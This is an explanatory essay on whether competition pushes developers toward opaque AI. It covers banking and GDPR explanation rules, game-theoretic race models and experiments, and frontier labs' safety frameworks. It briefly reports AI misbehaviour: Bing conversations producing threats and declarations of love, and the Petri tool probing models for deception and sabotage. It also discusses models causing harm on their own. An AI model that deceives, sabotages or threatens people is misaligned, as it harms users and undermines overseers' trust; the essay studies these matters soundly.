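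The guidance is not binding. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They excluded generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because they consider these technologies new and quickly changing. Banks must rely on their general risk management to decide how to control them. The most detailed guidance on checking models therefore does not apply to the models that are hardest to explain.

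At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. The announcement did not create a new rule.

Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a report in which the OCC said that banks might consider using more generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions. The OCC listed a lack of explainability among the challenges, along with privacy, cybersecurity and validation. By October, regulators were increasing their efforts to contain the risks of AI in banking, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up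 AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026).

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests that banks base controls on how much damage a system could do, how much authority it has and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced language model that only helps staff draft documents.

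Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability alongside other factors, such as whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. A bank can respond to a high risk by having a person approve each action, monitoring the system as it runs or testing it more rigorously. The framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves existing legal duties in place, so a bank that used a language model to refuse a loan would still owe the applicant accurate reasons. The model could easily write a convincing reason, but the bank would need a way to know that it was the true one.

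### The ten-euro phone contract

European law gives individuals a more direct claim to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good. She asked for an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018 and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

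The company said that it had given some social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and that it didn't have to say more because the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The city authorities in Vienna still refused to enforce the ruling, saying that the company had already met its obligation. She went back to court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the minimum that an expert appointed by the second court thought the company should disclose. It included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the woman had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had applied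 the same rule to them. A score that can be described this way sounds much like a scorecard. If so, the main obstacle to understanding it was secrecy, and the company could have explained it without losing any accuracy.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the bloc's highest court, ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. The court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm alone is not a sufficient explanation, and that it might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information contains a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally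 denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret.

The ruling removes one commercial advantage of black boxes, since a company can no longer refuse to explain a score just by declaring it secret. But it still allows models that nobody fully understands. A company can change an applicant's income in the input to a black box, rerun the model and report whether the answer changes. This helps the applicant, though it may not describe the principles the model applied. The right to an explanation is strongest where a decision is based solely on automated processing, so firms have some incentive to involve a human reviewer instead of building an interpretable model.

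### What buyers accept in place of an explanation

Outside regulated decisions such as lending, many organisations have adopted AI whose decisions cannot be explained as a scorecard's can. Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" reports that, in the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. These surveys count all kinds of AI, but much of the recent growth comes from language models, which are black boxes.

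In a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 percent of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17 percent said they were working to reduce it. This gap fits the claim that buyers reward capability, but does not prove it. A firm that uses a language model to draft emails, for example, may reasonably decide that having an employee read the drafts is protection enough, and so do no work on explainability.

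When mistakes are more serious, buyers and regulators have tended to accept substitutes for an explanation. For example, on 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that allows an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions"), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

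These conditions limit the harm that the AI can do and give physicians a chance to notice its mistakes, without requiring anyone to understand how it chose a treatment. The reassurance such checks provide depends on how many cases physicians review. If a mistake occurs in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. For a mistake that affects 3 percent of patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 is about 5 percent. So if physicians find no such mistake in 100 prescriptions, they can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than 3 percent of patients. If they find none in 500, they can be equally confident that it affects fewer than about 0.6 percent.

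That is probably good enough for acne creams, because a bad choice is unlikely to do lasting harm and a doctor can correct it. It would be a poor standard for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home, because a mistake that killed one patient in 500 could easily go unnoticed. The calculation also depends on later patients resembling the early ones and on physicians recognising mistakes.

Physician review also costs money, and Utah's schedule requires less of it as the number of patients grows. A company whose AI performs well can therefore serve more people with less supervision. Making the AI easier to understand would gain a company nothing under these rules unless it also led to better prescriptions.

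## 2013 to 2026: What models and experiments say about races

The competitive argument also depends on whether a firm that holds back loses to rivals that do not. Researchers cannot rerun the AI industry with more cautious firms, so they study the question using mathematical games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do, and experiments in which people are paid to play such games. Most of the games are about speed and safety in general. They apply to explainability if a system that people can understand is safer but slower to build or less capable.

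### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

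A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, represents how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, doing so rarely changes who wins.

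Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s and cost the team e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, which gives

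s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. For example, when µ is 2 and enmity (e) is 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers that chance to 20 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same µ and e, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when each also knows the other's. In the last case, the most capable team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it took more, the runner-up would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake.

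There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

We cannot use this model to test whether safety makes teams less competitive, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that it does when they subtract safety from the score. The teams still sometimes choose full precautions, so this disadvantage alone does not force them to be reckless.

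### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses an interpretable or an opaque design. If they choose the same design, each wins half the time. If they choose different designs, the opaque one wins 80 percent of the time. When an opaque system wins, it fails 20 percent of the time, which destroys the prize, and each firm loses 50.

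If both firms choose interpretable designs, each expects a payoff of 50. If both choose opaque ones, each has a 40 percent chance of winning with a working system, which is worth 40, and loses 10 on average to failures, leaving 30. If only one chooses an opaque design, that firm wins with a working system 64 percent of the time and loses 8 on average to failures, leaving 56. Its rival wins 20 percent of the time and also loses 8, leaving 12. The table gives these payoffs and two variations.

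| Opaque beats interpretable | Opaque winner fails | Both interpretable | Both opaque | Only one opaque: that firm | Only one opaque: its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50 each | 30 each | 56 | 12 |
| 80% | 40% | 50 each | 10 each | 32 | 4 |
| 55% | 20% | 50 each | 30 each | 38.5 | 39.5 |

With the original numbers, a firm does better with an opaque design whatever its rival does. It gets 56 instead of 50 if the rival's design is interpretable, and 30 instead of 12 if the rival's design is opaque. Both firms therefore choose opaque designs and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both chose interpretable ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that the competitive argument describes.

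If opaque systems fail 40 percent of the time, a firm that abandons mutual restraint gets a payoff of only 32, so restraint is stable as long as each firm trusts the other. Without trust, both still choose opaque designs, because 10 is better than 4. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

If failures stay at 20 percent but the opaque design wins only 55 percent of the time, its advantage is too small to justify the risk of failure, and the interpretable design is better whatever the rival does. The interpretable design's payoff is 50 rather than 38.5 when the rival is interpretable, and 39.5 rather than 30 when the rival is opaque.

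### When restraint can last

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a game where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the further the leading firm gets ahead of it, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour restraint.

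A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, does a simpler calculation for two sides deciding whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, both get zero. A side that builds alone gains W if the AI is safe and loses D if it is not, so building alone is a mistake if the chance of disaster is above W / (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. But each side acts on its own estimate of the chance, so a firm or government that thinks disaster very unlikely will want to race even if the real risk is high, and its rivals then have to respond.

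At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, cite this exchange and ask what such coordination would require. In their game, once the danger outweighs the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both do, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, a second stable outcome is possible, in which both race until disaster strikes.

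The two models concern different kinds of information, so this result does not contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once, so a leader that learns about its rivals finds out only how small its lead is. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to restraint by holding back too. Real laboratories make many decisions over several years, so information about what rivals are doing probably matters more to them. It does not always help, though. When firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

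### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, the industry spends more of its resources on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

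Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago told the university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why company leaders who warn about AI also invest heavily in building it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but in a market with few firms it can also make the race safer, because they can spend more on safety.

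In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assigns illustrative numbers to a similar race, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Laboratories | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
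| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chances so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that competition drives real laboratories. It is more useful for showing how much speed and risk depend on the advantage of arriving early. If that advantage is halved, the three laboratories take 29.4 months and the risk falls to 49 percent.

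Gan also tried making every laboratory spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent. The risk fell from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would have fallen further, but the laboratories responded by putting more of their computing power into capability research.

These models differ on what happens when one firm holds back alone. According to UChicago Harris, if a company can convincingly commit to safer, slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. If it slows only slightly and the prize is small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps, they may even speed up. Neither model supports the claim that a restrained firm must fail, but if Gan is right, one firm's restraint would do much less for everyone's safety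 than a rule that binds them all.

### People playing for money

People may not behave as these models predict. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online acted as rival companies in a race. Each round, a player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The leader won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

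Winners who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Losers faced no such risk. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent (55.8 percent of the time) as when it was 90 percent (56.4 percent). Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. In a version added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

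The rules reward an occasional Unsafe choice even at the highest risk, so such choices don't show that people ignore danger. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player has a 10 percent chance of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and expects about 99 units.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.4 times as high. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would therefore choose Unsafe about 70 percent of the time. But this result comes from an exploratory analysis and does not prove that the rival's choice caused the player's.

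The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Being behind predicted more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. It does suggest that rivals copy each other's risks, which would make it hard to return to safe choices once someone has taken a risk.

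Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and versions with three to five players. The models had no common strategy, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some could state the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and rewording the game could change their choices. Simulations like this are therefore poor evidence of how companies behave.

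### When safety helps a competitor

In all of these games, safety puts a developer at a disadvantage, but a safer system can also be a better product. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given companies a strong reason to build better tools for testing them. One example is Petri, an AI agent that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, after which another model scores the results. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, said "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can keep trying to improve.

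Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply in 2025 even as models became more capable, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This is good evidence that safety and capability can improve together, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced the same competition and was, by Rinehart's account, "a different story altogether". The scores come from Petri, which measures behaviour, so a company can improve its score without understanding its model any better. Rinehart warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

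Liability can also change the payoffs. Suppose that, in the original version of the worked example, a firm whose opaque system fails must pay an extra 40 in compensation. A firm that abandons mutual restraint causes a failure 16 percent of the time, so its expected payoff falls from 56 to 49.6, below the 50 it would get by staying interpretable. Mutual restraint is now stable, even though the opaque design is as capable as before. A firm that expected to lose 40 in business after a failure would have the same reason to stay interpretable.

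In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh similarly note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms take account of the harm they do to society. But compensation deters a firm only if someone can make it pay. A large enough disaster could bankrupt the firm or destroy the courts, and no court can reliably make a powerful state pay.

### Talk of a race

In a stag hunt, the outcome can depend on what firms believe about each other. In the version of the example where opaque systems fail 40 percent of the time, a firm should choose an interpretable design if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to choose one too. If warnings about a ruthless rival push that estimate below 25 percent, an opaque design becomes the better choice. The rival, seeing this, has a reason to choose an opaque design as well, which makes the warnings look right.

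*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and disputes that racing is in a country's own interest. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises governments and companies that use fear of a foreign rival to justify removing safety rules. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, and argues that a lead that disappears so quickly is not worth a lasting loss of safety.

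That evidence can also support the case for racing, since a country that slowed down could lose its lead within months. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, but much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation. If the race really is a prisoner's dilemma, calmer language will not change that, because each side does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do.

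### What nobody knows about real laboratories

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of 24 risks, level with dangerous capabilities. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations continued as they were. With practical safeguards, they put the chance at no more than 10 percent. These are opinions, but they suggest that many specialists consider the race dangerous, though not inevitable.

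To tell which game real laboratories are playing, we would need to know how likely their systems are to fail badly, how much of the damage they would pay for, and how much an early lead is worth. The value of a lead depends on how easily customers can switch later. Gan assumes or fits these values and says they are not estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model fitted to the rivalry between the United States and China, assumes that both countries learn about safety at the same fixed rate, which may not be true. Outsiders also know little about what laboratories believe about one another, or how quickly one would notice that another had slowed down or secretly sped up.

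The advantage of an opaque design should be easier to measure. A laboratory can train similar models with and without a requirement that people be able to follow their reasoning, and compare how well they perform. In the worked example, with a 20 percent failure rate, abandoning mutual restraint is worthwhile only if the opaque design wins more than about 71 percent of the time. A laboratory would still have to work out how a difference in test scores translates into a chance of winning customers.

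## 2022 to mid-2026: Laboratories' safety rules under competition

A laboratory competing with others can decide in advance which risks it will not take. When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, no developer had published a policy on which dangers would make it hold back a language model. Google and Microsoft responded within ten weeks. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft introduced a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology the next day. Google's advertisement for Bard included a false statement about a space telescope. Microsoft soon limited the length of Bing conversations because long ones had produced threats and declarations of love.

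These products put black boxes into mass use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years. Nobody had an interpretable chatbot to offer, so the companies had to choose between releasing a black box and waiting. Google had been waiting and, according to the Justice Department, stopped hesitating when Microsoft moved. Competition probably shortened the wait, but no published safety framework existed for it to override.

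### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A framework names a dangerous capability, specifies the safeguards that a model with that capability needs, and gives someone the authority to stop the model if the safeguards are inadequate.

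OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological weapons, among other dangers. OpenAI tests each new frontier model before release. If the model could help someone with only basic training create a known biological threat, it reaches the "High" threshold. Staff then write a report on the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users and restricting access. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. If a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, it reaches the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

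OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on a release and can reject the advisory group's advice, but they are also responsible for keeping up with competitors. A committee of the board oversees the process.

The frameworks also require very little understanding of the models. Under OpenAI's framework, staff can argue that a model will not cause severe harm by itself if they show that it lacks the ability, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems supervise its actions, or that it has no means of acting. None of these arguments requires explaining the model's internal computation.

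Some early supporters had hoped for stricter rules. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post, described a future in which a laboratory whose model might be able to seize control would have to understand the model's internal workings well enough to demonstrate that it was safe, or stop building larger ones. Anthropic's 2026 policy is much weaker. It includes research on models' internal workings among the methods Anthropic plans to use to assess its models once they can greatly speed up AI research, but does not require that research to succeed before Anthropic trains the next model.

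### Leike's testimony

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The team worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Leike said, as quoted in Lawfare, that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

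Leike was in a good position to know whether the team got the computing power it needed, but less well placed to know why the company's leaders made their choices. They might have favoured products because they feared rivals, because investors wanted revenue, or because they thought the research was going badly. In his statement, he also did not identify a safety rule that OpenAI broke. The promise of computing power comes closest, but the team's struggle for compute does not show how much of the promised amount it received.

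Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes beyond the evidence, since a company can take a risk seriously and still spend less on it than its safety researchers want. Fortune (2024) listed eight other people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. So many departures make it less likely that Leike's complaint was purely personal. However, people leave companies for many reasons, and colleagues who have discussed their grievances do not provide independent evidence.

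### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to cover cases where a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

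OpenAI's reason was that a careless release elsewhere would limit what its own safeguards could achieve. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model mostly sends malicious users to the rival and still blocks some innocent questions.

The reasoning is much weaker for harm that a model might cause by itself. If each poorly controlled model had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second such model would raise the total chance to almost 2 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk, if properly applied, should therefore rule out lowering safeguards in these cases. Similarly, for explainability, a rival's failure to understand its own model does not make it safer for OpenAI to use a model that OpenAI does not understand.

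Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One problem is that the least careful company sets the minimum. If a rival's filter stops 20 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle weaken a filter that stops 95 percent until it stops 25 percent, and still be more protective than the rival. OpenAI would at least have to announce the change.

The same revision removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm and that the company would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules. It also gave its more frequent model releases as a reason to rely more on automated tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.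 The speed of releases was clearly influencing how OpenAI tested its models, though a shorter review does not prove that the testing got worse, since automated tests can be quicker without being less effective.

OpenAI had rewritten its rule to permit weaker safeguards when a rival put it under pressure. Permitting weaker safeguards is less serious than using them, and the rule's conditions would limit OpenAI somewhat if it kept to them. However, the same leaders who want to release a model would decide whether OpenAI had met those conditions.

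### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing safety report

A few weeks earlier, on 25 March 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to everyone, free of charge, before publishing the results of its safety tests. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google published nothing about safety testing that day. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, another name for a system card, because it considered the release "experimental".

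According to Fortune (2025), critics said that this broke public promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google then published a six-page card and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In Fortune's coverage of the card, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, described it as "meager". Google published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public first got access to the model. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

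The delay matters more for a black box than it would for an interpretable model. Outsiders cannot inspect Gemini's reasoning as they could inspect a scorecard, so they depend on the developer's account of its tests, which they did not have for several weeks. Google's defence also makes the promise easy to avoid, because the developer decides which releases are experimental, and the public could use this one despite the label.

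I would count this as a case in which a company overruled its promise in practice, although Google disputes that.

Google's motive is less clear. It did not say it was rushing to beat a rival, and Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published system cards with their models. Those companies were under the same competitive pressure, so pressure alone does not explain what Google did. But Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and a company can keep a promise to publish while telling outsiders little.

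### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a broader comparison. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators, each covering a particular disclosure, such as how much computation the final training run used or whether outsiders could repeat the company's risk tests. The researchers collect information about each company, score it, and let the company respond before they publish.

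| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers collected |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own searches for six |

The average fell by 17 points between the last two editions, but this overstates the decline in disclosure. In 2024, companies could earn points by disclosing something for the first time in their reports to the researchers. For 2025, the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored a different group of companies, including xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points.

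Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Among companies in both editions, Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost 6 or fewer. IBM and Writer improved significantly.

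This pattern does not look like a uniform effect of competition. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much each company values transparency. Companies that sell mostly to other businesses did best, perhaps because their customers ask for more information. But the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not competing to build the most capable models. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

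The index also measures how open a company is about its practices, not whether anyone understands its models. A developer could publish its training data, energy use and test results without knowing why its model gave a particular answer. Only a few indicators are closely related to explainability, such as one on "intermediate tokens", meaning the chain of thought. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that capability is displacing explainability, though it does leave outsiders with less information when they cannot look inside the model.

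### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy came closest to a veto. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes it as saying that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund found that this version, from 2023, already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

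Anthropic followed the rule the first time it mattered. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post that draws on an article in TIME, safety evaluators found in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, so it activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards that its policy required. These included classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content.

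Holden Karnofsky, who later led the revision of the policy, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a rule of this kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) says that the work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and that customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Anthropic (2026) says that it did this alone and at a reasonable cost. The same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, saying that the relevant threats did not justify it. The blogger Zvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had changed requirements when they were inconvenient.

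The next set of safeguards would have been far more burdensome. People generally read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to protect more capable models from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders thought such models might well arrive within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Anthropic also cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

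In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

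Some commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. Anthropic's promise to delay covers only cases involving "highly capable" models, which it defined in February as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Its promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is not limited to such models.

| What Anthropic knows | What it undertakes to do |
|---|---|
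| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the competitors' safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

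The table leaves out the situation at the centre of the competitive argument, in which a careless rival is level with Anthropic, and the company has no duty to delay in that case. Even when most rivals are careful, Anthropic may not have enough evidence about all of them. If each of five competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so is about 33 percent. In April, Anthropic added that it might consider a pause in other circumstances, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

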